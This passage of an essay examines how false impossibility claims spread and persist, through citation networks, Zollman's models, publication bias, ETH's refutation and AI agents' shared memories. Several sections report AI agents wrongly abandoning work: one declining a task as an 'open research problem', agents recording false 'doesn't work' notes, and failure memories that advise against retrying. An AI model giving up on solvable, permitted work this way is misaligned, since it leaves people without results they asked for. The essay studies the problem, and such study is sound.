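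Only ten of the papers reported original data on whether the protein and related molecules were abnormally present in the patients' muscle fibres. Four supported the claim, but all four came from the same laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or refuted it. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer among the thousands in a typical sample. Another two of the six came from the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers.

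| | Supporting the claim | Weakening or refuting it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with original data | 4 | 6 |
| Share of the citations to those ten papers | 94% | 6% |
| All citations in the network by 2007 | 636 | 21 |
| Citation paths by 2007 | 220,553 | 28 |

A citation path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold.

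The number of paths grows this quickly because each new paper extends every path from the papers it cites. Suppose three papers cite one experiment, three later papers each cite all of those, and the pattern continues until there are five generations. The 15 papers then contain 39 citations, and 243 paths lead from the newest three papers back to the experiment. A reader who follows any of them will find agreement at every step, but there is still only one experiment. In Greenberg's network, 95% of all paths ran through four review articles by the same research group, and those reviews contained no new data on the claim.

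Some citations also changed the claim. A related idea was that the protein builds up before other damage appears. An early paper suggested only that the deposits "may represent early changes", but a later one stated as fact that they come first, citing the early paper. Greenberg calls this conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone "citation transmutation". Nine of the 37 citations for this idea led to papers that didn't mention the timing. In another case, researchers found no sign of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited this as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

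Greenberg then tested whether neglect of the critical papers could explain the claim's authority. He ranked the papers using a standard method for measuring the authority of web pages and other linked documents. In the real network, the ten most authoritative papers all supported the claim. He also simulated a network in which every supportive statement acknowledged the comparable critical evidence available at the time. In that network, five of the six critical papers ranked as authorities too.

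The same habits appeared in grant applications. Greenberg requested 27 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, all of them funded. Eight contained biased or distorted citations, some of which the applicants used to justify the proposed research. Once funded, researchers have a reason to interpret their results in line with the claim, and their papers add more citations.

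Greenberg's study covers a single claim, and he didn't test whether it was true. Deciding what a sentence asserts also involves judgement. A second researcher checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all ten with original data. The pattern has also turned up elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applied his method to the literature on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Fifty-one follow-up studies cited each other heavily, while a paper that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

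Even a modest error rate can matter in a long chain of citations. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, mentions a check of 306 ecology citations, 7.2% of which did not support the claim at all. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a chain of five citations would have a 31% chance of containing at least one error.

The claim Greenberg studied was that something is present, so his findings may not fully apply to claims that something is impossible. He thinks the critical results failed to spread partly because a failure to find something gives people little to write about. Evidence against an impossibility claim would be a success, which people have more reason to discuss. Bohm's theory should have had this advantage, but physicists kept citing von Neumann against such theories. Reviews can amplify either kind of claim, and a guess of either kind can come to be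 cited as fact. Both patterns fit the reception of *Perceptrons*.

### The no-cloning theorem

A famous name and thousands of citations are no reason to think a claim is false, either. According to the no-cloning theorem, no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. This is one of the best-known impossibility results in physics, and it is true if quantum mechanics is correct.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a machine can copy a photon polarised vertically, written V, and one polarised horizontally, H. It turns V into VV and H into HH. A photon can also be polarised diagonally, in a state that combines the two equally, (V + H)/√2. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must treat each part of the combination as it would treat that part alone. It therefore produces

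(VV + HH)/√2,

but two true copies of the diagonal photon would be

(V + H)/√2 × (V + H)/√2 = (VV + VH + HV + HH)/2.

An experiment can tell these states apart. If someone measures whether each photon is vertical or horizontal, the machine's two photons always agree, while two true copies would disagree half the time.

The no-cloning theorem came out of a mistaken paper by Nick Herbert, which proposed a device for sending signals faster than light. Peres recalls in *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name* that the journal *Foundations of Physics* asked him to review it in 1981. In Herbert's scheme, two people would share a pair of entangled photons, and one of them would choose between two kinds of measurement. The other person can't learn that choice from a single photon, but could from many exact copies of it. Herbert's device was supposed to use a laser to make copies that were close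 enough to exact.

Peres knew that Herbert's paper had to be wrong because it violated relativity, but he couldn't find the error. He recommended publication because he expected the search for the error to lead to progress. Soon afterwards William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published the no-cloning theorem, and so did Dennis Dieks, who much later defended von Neumann's proof. The physicist John Wheeler suggested the title of Wootters and Zurek's paper, "A single quantum cannot be cloned". Another reviewer of Herbert's paper, GianCarlo Ghirardi, had already found the argument from linearity and recommended rejection. In *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning* (2013), Ghirardi describes himself as the first to derive the theorem.

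Like the Ingenia Theorem, the no-cloning theorem has a name that leaves out its conditions. The theorem forbids only perfect copies, and only when the input could be any of several overlapping states. The machine in the proof copies vertically and horizontally polarized photons without error. Physicists later worked out how good an imperfect copy can be, and how to make copies with a method that sometimes fails. Peres even thought the theorem was not a valid reason to reject Herbert's paper, because the laser produced a messy mixture rather than an exact copy.

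The omission did much less harm here, probably because the proof is short enough for any physics student to see what it assumes. The proof also passes the test for proving too much, because it doesn't rule out copying ordinary text, which is easy to do. The letters of a text are fully distinct from one another, like the vertical and horizontal photons, and the contradiction appears only for combinations such as the diagonal one.

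In *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*, Ortigoso (2017) reports that the physicist James Park had proved the result twelve years before the others. Park's article had received only 11 citations, none of which referred to the proof, while Dieks's had more than 650. Both proofs establish the same fact, so the number of citations doesn't measure how well supported a result is. Herbert's paper had given physicists a reason to care about copying, and quantum cryptography later gave them a practical use for the theorem, so the difference in citations may not be due to the catchy name alone.

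### Names and research agents

A label may also have discouraged the agent that declined a quantum-computing task, calling it an "open research problem". But that case can't show how much the label mattered, and the label wasn't the name of a theorem, which might discourage an agent more.

An experiment could measure the effect of a name or a list of citations. Researchers would give agents a problem with a known solution that the agents can't look up, along with a theorem that rules out one class of methods but not the one that works. Some agents would see the theorem with its conditions, some would see only a general statement that the problem is impossible to solve, and others would see the same statement with an impressive name or a long list of citations. The researchers could then compare how often each group searches for a solution, how much of its budget it uses and how often it succeeds.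 The experiment would also need problems that really are impossible. Otherwise, an agent that ignored every theorem would get the best score.

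## How shared records keep a false limit alive

When an agent wrongly decides that a method can't work, the harm is mostly limited to its own run. If it writes this conclusion in a shared record, other agents may skip the method too, and then nobody produces the result that would correct the note.

A shared record can keep a false limit alive on very little evidence. Suppose ten agents are due to try a method one after another. They give even odds that it can solve their problem, and if it can, each attempt has an independent 10% chance of finding the solution. If the method can solve the problem and all ten agents try it, they have a 65% chance of finding the solution. But if the first agent fails and writes "this doesn't work", and the other nine move on, the chance drops to 10% because only one agent has tried. That single failure should have lowered the probability that the method works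 only from 50% to about 47%.

If no solution exists, the same note prevents nine wasted attempts, which is why groups keep such records. But a reader can't tell from the note alone whether a solution exists. The note may even become more convincing with age, since nobody has contradicted it.

### Zollman's model

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this trap with a model devised by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between an old option, which everyone knows the value of, and a new one that is either better or worse. Only those who use the new option produce evidence about which it is. Each researcher starts with some confidence that the new option is better. In every round, they use the option they think is better, look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to,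 and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers consider a new treatment. Two of them, C and D, think it is probably better than the old one, so they test it. Suppose they are right, but each gets a mildly bad result, one with a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

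| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | Tests it? | Belief after seeing both results | Belief after seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | No | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | No | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | Yes | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | Yes | 46% | 56% |

If the researchers share their results, all four beliefs fall below 50%. Everyone then uses the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one, so they never learn that the new one was better. The chance of two bad results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had seen only her own result, she would have tested the new treatment again. A good result, which had a 60% chance, would have raised her belief back to 66%.

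In this example, the results are reported honestly and all four researchers interpret them correctly, but they all stop at the same time.

Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes in which the new option was better, with random starting beliefs and 10,000 runs for each network. A run ended when everyone had gone back to the old option or was more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better. In one network, the cycle, each researcher saw the results of two neighbours. The wheel also linked one member to everybody else, and in the complete network everyone saw everyone's results. The cycle settled on the better option most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. But when the complete network did settle on it, it did so much faster.

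The complete network did worse than the wheel despite having no central member, so the problem is not just that the bad luck of the wheel's central member reaches everyone. Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six researchers. Among those with six, the best predictor of success was low density, meaning that few of the possible links existed. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have cut the group in two.

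Dense networks are both fast and error-prone because every result reaches everyone at once. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched options in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. Beliefs in the complete network also stayed closer to 50%, so it took less evidence to make researchers switch. When only one researcher was still testing the new option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only nearby researchers, so someone elsewhere keeps testing the option, but good results also spread slowly.

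The group can settle on the wrong answer only when the new option is better. If the new option is worse, those who believe in it keep testing it until their results put them off, so the group always ends up with the right answer, and a well-connected group gets there sooner. Applied to impossibility claims, the model suggests that being well connected does a group no harm when a limit is real but makes it more likely to keep believing in a false one.

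### Fewer links help only in hard cases

Zollman wrote that the three networks stayed in the same order whatever numbers went into the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a much wider range of numbers and found that the difference between the networks often disappeared (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017).

Zollman's two options were almost equally good, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In groups of ten, where each researcher made 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also had less to gain from a sparse network. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the cycle took nearly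 100 times as long, averaging 1,977 rounds against 20.

Fewer links help when the group is small, each round brings little data and the options are hard to tell apart. Otherwise they only slow the group down, although Rosenstock and colleagues never found a case in this model where the cycle was less reliable. In their 2016 preprint, they called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version is more cautious, which seems right because nobody knows which parameter values describe a real research community.

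Half a dozen agents with a few experiments each on a hard problem are more like the cases in which links between researchers do harm, while a large swarm with a fast, exact verifier is more like the easy cases. But the model also assumes that each researcher's results are independent. Copies of one AI model often fail together, so a hundred copies may behave like a much smaller group.

Links between researchers become more useful if the researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers do this at random. The cycle did better when they explored in about 5% of rounds, but the complete network did better at 35%. At the higher rate, someone was always retrying the rejected option, and everyone in a complete network found out when it worked. Here too, the differences faded as the better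 option became easier to recognise.

Experiments with language models also suggest that the pattern of links matters, but not in a way that gives a simple rule. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) kept the agents, their first answers, the tasks and the amount of interaction fixed, and varied only who could communicate with whom. This changed how quickly the group improved and how much of its diversity it lost. Concentrated influence could help or hurt, depending on which agents had it. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested the idea that disagreement helps a group if it is temporary. Groups built on GPT-4o-mini fitted the prediction. Groups built on Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited only when the agents revised their beliefs as well as their output, so making agents produce more varied answers may not be enough to preserve a real alternative.

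### When failures go unpublished

Real researchers publish selectively, unlike those in Zollman's model, who report every result to their neighbours. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how selective publication can turn a false claim into an accepted fact.

In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly. A test supports a false claim with probability α and fails to support a true one with probability β. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ of the negative ones. Readers update on the published results by Bayes' rule, without allowing for the unpublished ones. Testing stops once the community is nearly certain that the claim is true or false.

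For a false claim, the share of published tests that support it is

α / (α + (1 − α)ρ).

Nissen and colleagues give an example with α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, in which readers start out 10% confident in a false claim. The formula gives 71% as the share of published results that support the claim. Each published positive result multiplies the reader's odds by 3, and each negative one halves them. If fifty tests go as expected, ten are positive and forty are negative, but only four of the negative results are published. A reader of those 14 papers becomes 99.8% confident in the claim. Someone who saw all fifty results would put its probability below one in a hundred million. With these error rates, journals would have to publish about 40% of negative results before reading the literature stopped raising confidence in the false claim on average.

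A rate of 10% is plausible. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 24 negative trials, they had published only three as negative and another five in a form that made them look positive.

Publication bias should have the opposite effect on impossibility claims and work against false ones, because the failures that support such a claim tend to go unpublished, while a success that contradicts it is easy to publish. In the model's terms, the positive claim is now "some method works", which is true when the limit is false. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* finds that true claims are almost always accepted. With the error rates above, 94% of the published tests of a true claim would support it.

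This protection is weaker than the example suggests. In the example, a test of a true claim succeeds 60% of the time, but an attempt on a hard open problem may succeed 5% of the time or less. In the model, researchers also keep testing until they are nearly certain. If they give up on a method after six tries, as the TabPFN agent did, journals may never have a success to publish.

Unpublished failures can even help keep a route open. The method in the earlier example, if it works at all, succeeds in one attempt in twenty. Twenty known failures lowered the probability that it works from 50% to 26%. If only two of those failures are published, readers will still put the probability at 47%. They will be too optimistic, and some will repeat work that has already failed, but they will keep trying. An unpublished failure therefore has the same effect as a missing link in Zollman's network.

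Journals tend to favour positive results, whereas records kept by AI agents can favour failures, because recording a failure takes an agent almost no effort and designers often ask for it. A failed search can also be published as a positive result if the researcher presents it as a discovery that something is impossible. Journals may then favour the false limit over the attempts that would have cast doubt on it.

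### A false note about stacking blocks

An experiment at MIT shows that a false note can hold an agent back. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents alone on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each, with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and no assigned task. Every hour the software cleared the agent's working context and reset the island. Only the agent's files survived, so in each session it relied on notes from earlier sessions, much as a researcher relies on colleagues' reports.

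The researchers then gave each agent four goals, with an hour on a fresh island for each goal. They compared these agents with thirteen new ones that used the same model and software but had empty memory files. Experience usually helped. For example, eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with only two of the new agents. But experience gave no clear advantage in building the tallest tower. Two experienced agents reached only four blocks, fewer than any new agent.

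Agent 7, one of the weak tower builders, had a false note in its memory that the "Place" command could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief from the agent's files, then ran the edited and original versions five times each on every goal. The edited version built significantly taller towers. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the note had caused the original's shorter towers.

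Erasing true notes, by contrast, hurt Agent 2. It had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, and without its notes on this, its average fell from six towers to two. The effect on Agent 1 was mixed, because even a correct note can lead an agent to neglect a better method. Agent 1 had learned to throw blocks in mid-jump, which sends them much higher. Without that note, it needed 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the island's highest point. But when the goal was to get as many objects up there as it could, it did better without the note, apparently because it went back to carrying and placing them.

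The agents rarely deleted anything they had written. One agent had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed. It discovered by chance that this was wrong when it tried again at a greater height, and it then used the rock to reach the highest point. The procedure did not make agents recheck such notes, and Agent 7 made no similar chance discovery about its blocks.

The experiment tested removing only one false belief, so it can't show how common such beliefs are. Cloos and colleagues note that different agents recorded different errors, and suggest that agents could correct each other by sharing what they find. That could work if several agents have tried the same thing and compare results. But if the others trust the file without checking it, sharing would spread Agent 7's belief to all thirteen.

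### Agreement without new evidence

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents do share a memory. Over six rounds in each run, six agents received information, some of it false, and proposed claims for a shared store. An admission policy determined which claims were kept. At the end, a separate model answered a question using only the store. All the facts were invented, so the models couldn't know the answers from training.

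When the store contained one false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the four language models tested repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The models could decline to answer, and did so in all 1,551 cases where the store was empty.

A true claim in the store made a large difference. With one true and one false claim present, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of cases, though it sometimes gave both answers. With three or more false claims against one true one, the figure rose to 42%. Li and colleagues could measure this protection only in scenarios where an authoritative source later confirmed the truth. When the false claim is that something is impossible, the record may contain no true claim to counter it, because that claim would have to come from someone who tried the approach anyway.

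The researchers also tested whether agents make the problem worse by reading claims in the store and writing them back in different words. They let every claim into the store and ran sixty scenarios twice, once with the agents able to read the store and once without.

| | Claude Opus 5, reading on | Claude Opus 5, reading off | Qwen3.5-9B, reading on | Qwen3.5-9B, reading off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
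| Claims put forward per run | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims stored, all runs | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Final answers that were false | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

When the Claude agents could read the store, they proposed almost four times as many claims, but hardly any more false ones ended up in it. Reading mostly led them to agree with claims already there. Similarly, in the citation network around the muscle disease, the number of supporting paths grew much faster than the evidence. The experiment can't show whether such agreement helps a false claim get accepted, because the policy accepted every claim. It could well matter in a store that admits claims by vote, which Li and colleagues did not test in this way.

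Policies that counted near-identical claims as one source blocked word-for-word copies of a false claim, but reworded copies got through and led to false answers in about two thirds of cases or more. These policies also rejected most true claims. The best practical policy admitted only claims from sources labelled authoritative, and kept false answers to between 6% and 9% overall. But when the researchers gave a reworded false claim an authoritative label, 70% of the answers were false. A false limit with a theorem's name attached might also get past such a filter.

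### One list of failures that helped and one that misled

Good notes on failure can save a group a lot of work. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents work on the same question and share notes on what they have established, tried and ruled out. An agent can also ask for the full history behind a note. With one of the tested models, teams of two agents got 71.2% of a set of difficult web-research questions right, compared with 59.0% for a system in which a central agent divided up the work.

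Agents on one team were asked when a certain nineteenth-century shop in Shanghai was founded. One agent read a teammate's notes, which listed six shops and the problem with each, such as a founding date that was too late or no link to a bank named in the clues. The teammate had written that the right shop was still unidentified and suggested looking for one that sold foreign cloth. The agent checked the strongest remaining candidate, found nothing, and then followed the suggestion, which led it to a shop called Dafeng and the correct answer, 1853. The teammate never found Dafeng and answered 1885.

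These notes worked because they included a reason for each rejection and left the overall question open. An agent could check "founded in 1907, too late" against the question within seconds. A statement that no shop in Shanghai fitted, with no reasons given, would have been much more harmful.

In another run, the same system led an agent to a wrong answer even though the notes contained the evidence against it. The task was to identify a historic building that met eight conditions. The notes recorded that a former prison in Texas failed at least two of the conditions, including the one about its town's population. But they also repeatedly described the prison as the only confirmed match for an unusual clue about a person whose father had taught at a university. The agent searched for another match, found none, and treated this as support for the prison. It gave the prison as its answer with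 65% confidence, but the correct answer was Fort Henry.

The error resembles a false limit. According to the notes, the team had found no other match so far, but the agent acted as if none existed. It then explained away the failed conditions because it had no alternative match to consider.

Hu and colleagues suggest labelling each candidate as active, ruled out or failed on a hard condition, and blocking any answer with a recorded hard failure, however strong the evidence for it looks. This rule would have blocked the Texas answer, but it would also have blocked the correct answer, Fort Henry, if an agent had wrongly recorded a hard failure for it. The safeguard depends on accurate checks behind the labels, and it makes a wrong "ruled out" label harder to reverse.

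The researchers chose these two runs as illustrations, so the runs can't show which outcome is more common. The overall scores suggest that sharing helped more than it hurt on these questions. Hu and colleagues warn that agents that keep reading the same prominent notes may settle on an answer too early, but they report that results stayed varied in teams of up to eight copies of one model.

### "Do not retry"

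In some systems, advice against a route gets stronger each time an agent fails on it. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-research system with a shared Failure Memory. Each entry records the type of failure, a description that ties it to the task, advice on what to do instead, how many times the failure has occurred and when it last occurred. When an agent fails in a way that matches an existing entry, the system raises the count, and a higher count strengthens the "do not retry" advice that other agents receive.

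This makes sense for a web page that won't load or a search query that keeps returning nothing useful. Eight agents shouldn't each have to discover the same broken link, and repeated failures are good evidence that the link is broken. The system as a whole also scored better overall than the five systems it was compared with on two sets of research tasks. The researchers tested several of its other parts separately but not Failure Memory, so it's unclear how much Failure Memory contributed.

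The same memory also covers abandoned lines of work and rejected claims. A count is much less informative there, because copies of a model may all have tried the same flawed version of an idea. Agents that follow the advice also stop trying the idea, so the count doesn't change however much the models or tools improve, unless someone ignores the advice or the system drops the entry.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues also allow reports on failed runs to be loaded into the memory before related tasks begin. This could keep an agent from repeating a known mistake, but it also means an agent can start work with advice against a route that nobody has tried on its problem.

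## How groups overturn false limits

The usual way to overturn a false limit is to produce the supposedly impossible thing in a form that others can check, as with Karatsuba's method and the 604 spheres. Somebody has to keep looking for it, and groups can make that more likely by sharing partial results, discarding old ones, or trying to refute a finding before anyone relies on it. The evidence for these practices is recent and comes mostly from tasks with a numerical score.

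### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to determine whether some assignment of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had lowered this to about 1.31ⁿ, or 2^(0.39n). ETH was the hypothesis that this improvement had a limit, with every method needing at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some constant c greater than 0.

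The new algorithms take

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps, where the O hides a constant factor. Without that factor, the exponent per variable is log log n / √log n, which shrinks toward zero extremely slowly.

| Number of variables | Exponent per variable |
|---|---|
| 2^100 | 0.66 |
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 0.02 |

Whatever value of c somebody proposes, the exponent per variable eventually drops below it, so ETH is false.

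The algorithms are useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version tries every assignment on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that even improved algorithms of the same type would not beat the best existing methods below about 2^6000 variables. These sizes don't affect the case against ETH, which was a claim about what happens as n grows without limit.

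Researchers soon had several reasons to trust the result. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) lists OpenAI's preprint with the date 17 October and Anthropic's with 26 October. Anthropic reports that its model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH, and Szeider confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended result.

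Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he hadn't verified the proof but considered the hypothesis "toast". By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that traded the best possible bound for simplicity. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation that appeared about a month after the first two. Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves agreed to help study OpenAI's proof, along with Ryan Williams.

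Before October, the case for ETH rested partly on failed attempts to refute it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), published after the refutations, includes a draft from about 2024 that lists reasons for believing several similar conjectures. The first reason for each is that many people had looked for a faster method without finding one, which the draft calls "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. By that standard, ETH was much better supported than Kolmogorov's conjecture, since specialists had worked on 3-SAT for decades.

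### What happened to the results that relied on ETH

Researchers had proved hundreds, perhaps thousands, of theorems showing that if ETH is true, no method can solve a particular problem in less than a given time. The theorems are still valid, because each one explicitly assumed ETH. But now that we know ETH is false, we can't use them to judge how hard the problems are.

Most of these impossibility results survive in a slightly weaker form, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. A typical proof translates a 3-SAT puzzle into another problem. Suppose a puzzle of size s becomes a problem about a flat network, one that can be drawn without crossing lines, of size L = s². A method that solved the network problem in 2^(L^0.4) steps would then solve the puzzle in about 2^(s^0.8) steps. The new algorithms are far slower than that on large puzzles, because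 the exponent in their running time, n · log log n / √log n, eventually exceeds n^0.8, and even n^0.99.

The proofs can therefore use a weaker assumption, that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε greater than 0. Brunner and colleagues prove that this assumption is equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, or SH, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, nine years before ETH.

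| Problem | Exponents ruled out if ETH were true | Exponents ruled out if SH is true |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring the n points of a network with three colours | Anything that grows more slowly than n | n^(1−ε) |
| Finding a round trip through all n points of a flat network | Anything that grows more slowly than √n | n^(1/2−ε) |
| Finding k mutually linked points in a k-by-k grid, one in each row | Anything that grows more slowly than k log k | k^(1−ε) |

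As the last row shows, bounds that depended on factors as small as log k lose some precision after the change, because SH can't detect such factors.

Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". They have a good case, although SH is also unproven, and they list still weaker assumptions to use if SH fails. The refutation did completely overturn some other conjectures, including the strong version of ETH. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* points out that another was the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, which neither company's paper had mentioned.

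### Erdős's unit-distance conjecture

Suppose we place points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly 1 unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with a spacing of 1 has 180 such pairs. If we shrink the grid until a chess knight's move has length 1, there are 288, because a knight can move in eight directions, while neighboring grid points lie in only four. In larger grids, some lengths occur in even more directions, so the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than the number of points.

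In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. For any fixed δ greater than 0, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, on the order of n^(4/3), was much weaker and had not changed since 1984. In 2026 a model at OpenAI constructed arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows, which disproved it.

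The mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have accepted the result for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it, according to The Decoder. Human mathematicians also cleaned up the argument and published a companion paper. Their approval carried some weight because one of them, Thomas Bloom, had rejected an earlier OpenAI announcement. In October 2025, according to Live in the Future, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions that others had already published.

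Belief in the conjecture may have delayed its refutation. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says this belief probably limited human progress. She is judging in hindsight, but the construction is consistent with her view. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model didn't invent anything fundamentally new. The tools already existed in a distant field, and apparently nobody had used them on this problem.

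ETH and the unit-distance conjecture had only been conjectured, so these cases show how a group can correct a mistaken guess, which is easier than correcting a proof that people believe is complete.

### How often are such conjectures wrong?

A list of overturned conjectures is a misleading guide to how often limits are false, since nobody writes up the conjectures that survived another attempt. The problems still open may also be quite different from the resolved ones. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. These failures are weak evidence about the unsolved problems, as any set of attempts by similar models would be.

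The same release also included a proof of the famous unique games conjecture. If some problems are easy to check but hard to solve, the conjecture limits how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to many hard problems. Anyone who had concluded from the disproof of ETH that such conjectures are generally false would have been wrong about this one.

### A symmetry that a theorem had left out

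A correct theorem can forbid less than people think. In the 1960s, physicists were looking for a symmetry that would relate particles with different spins. One scheme, SU(6), worked quite well for slow particles, but nobody could reconcile it with relativity. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula explained why in *All Possible Symmetries of the S Matrix* (1967). They proved that, under a few general conditions, a theory's only symmetries are the familiar ones of space and time and "internal" ones, which act separately from them and can't change a particle's spin.

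A simple collision gives the basic idea. Every symmetry of this type comes with a conserved quantity, one whose total is the same before and after a collision. Let two identical particles meet head-on along the x-axis, each with momentum p. Conservation of energy and momentum determines how fast they leave, but they can leave at any angle θ. Now suppose that a further symmetry also conserved the sum of the squares of their momenta along x. That sum is 2p² before the collision and 2p² cos²θ afterwards, so

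cos²θ = 1.

The particles could only continue straight ahead or bounce straight back. Real particles scatter in all directions, so this extra symmetry can't exist in a realistic theory.

Coleman and Mandula assumed that two symmetry operations A and B combine through the difference AB − BA. This was the standard mathematics of symmetry, and it covered every example physicists knew. In the early 1970s, Yuri Golfand and Evgeny Likhtman in Moscow, and several physicists working on early string theory, found symmetries whose operations combine through the sum AB + BA. Such a supersymmetry can turn a particle of spin ½ into one of spin 0 and back. Two of these operations together amount to a shift in space or time. The conserved quantity for such a shift is ordinary energy or momentum, so the scattering angle can still vary.

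In 1974 Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino published a working theory with a symmetry that relates particles of different spin, for interacting particles in ordinary four-dimensional spacetime. The theory was consistent with Coleman and Mandula's theorem because it didn't meet one of the theorem's assumptions, but it refuted the broader claim that no such symmetry can exist. Wess and Zumino developed it by extending an idea from string theory, not by searching Coleman and Mandula's proof for a gap.

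A year later, Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius repeated the analysis with both kinds of operation allowed and found that supersymmetry was essentially the only addition. Dropping the assumption had therefore led to a new possibility and then to a stronger limit, which covered more kinds of symmetry than the original. Experiments have found no sign of the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts, so it may not exist in nature, but that doesn't affect the argument, which is about what a consistent theory can contain.

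### Sharing partial results

Unlike Wess and Zumino, AI agents that work separately can't build on what others have found, so their failures may make a task look harder than it is. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) compared teams of identical agents, which shared a set of files, with the same number of agents working alone. One test was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar computer games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Teams of five finished a game in 8.0% of trials on average, while at least one of five separate agents finished in 2.2%. It took 33 separate agents to match the team of five.

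The difference was largest on the game LP85. Single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five copies of the same model finished the game in 65% of trials. If a model able to finish the game had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, 64 failures would lower the probability that Sonnet 4.6 was able to from 50% to below 4%. The failures were good evidence that a single agent would fail again under the same conditions, but "Sonnet 4.6 can't solve LP85" would have been a false limit.

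Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has several stages, and agent i would take the time X_ij to complete stage j. The time taken by the best separate agent is

min over i of (X_i1 + X_i2 + …),

while a team that shares every completed stage takes

(min over i of X_i1) + (min over i of X_i2) + ….

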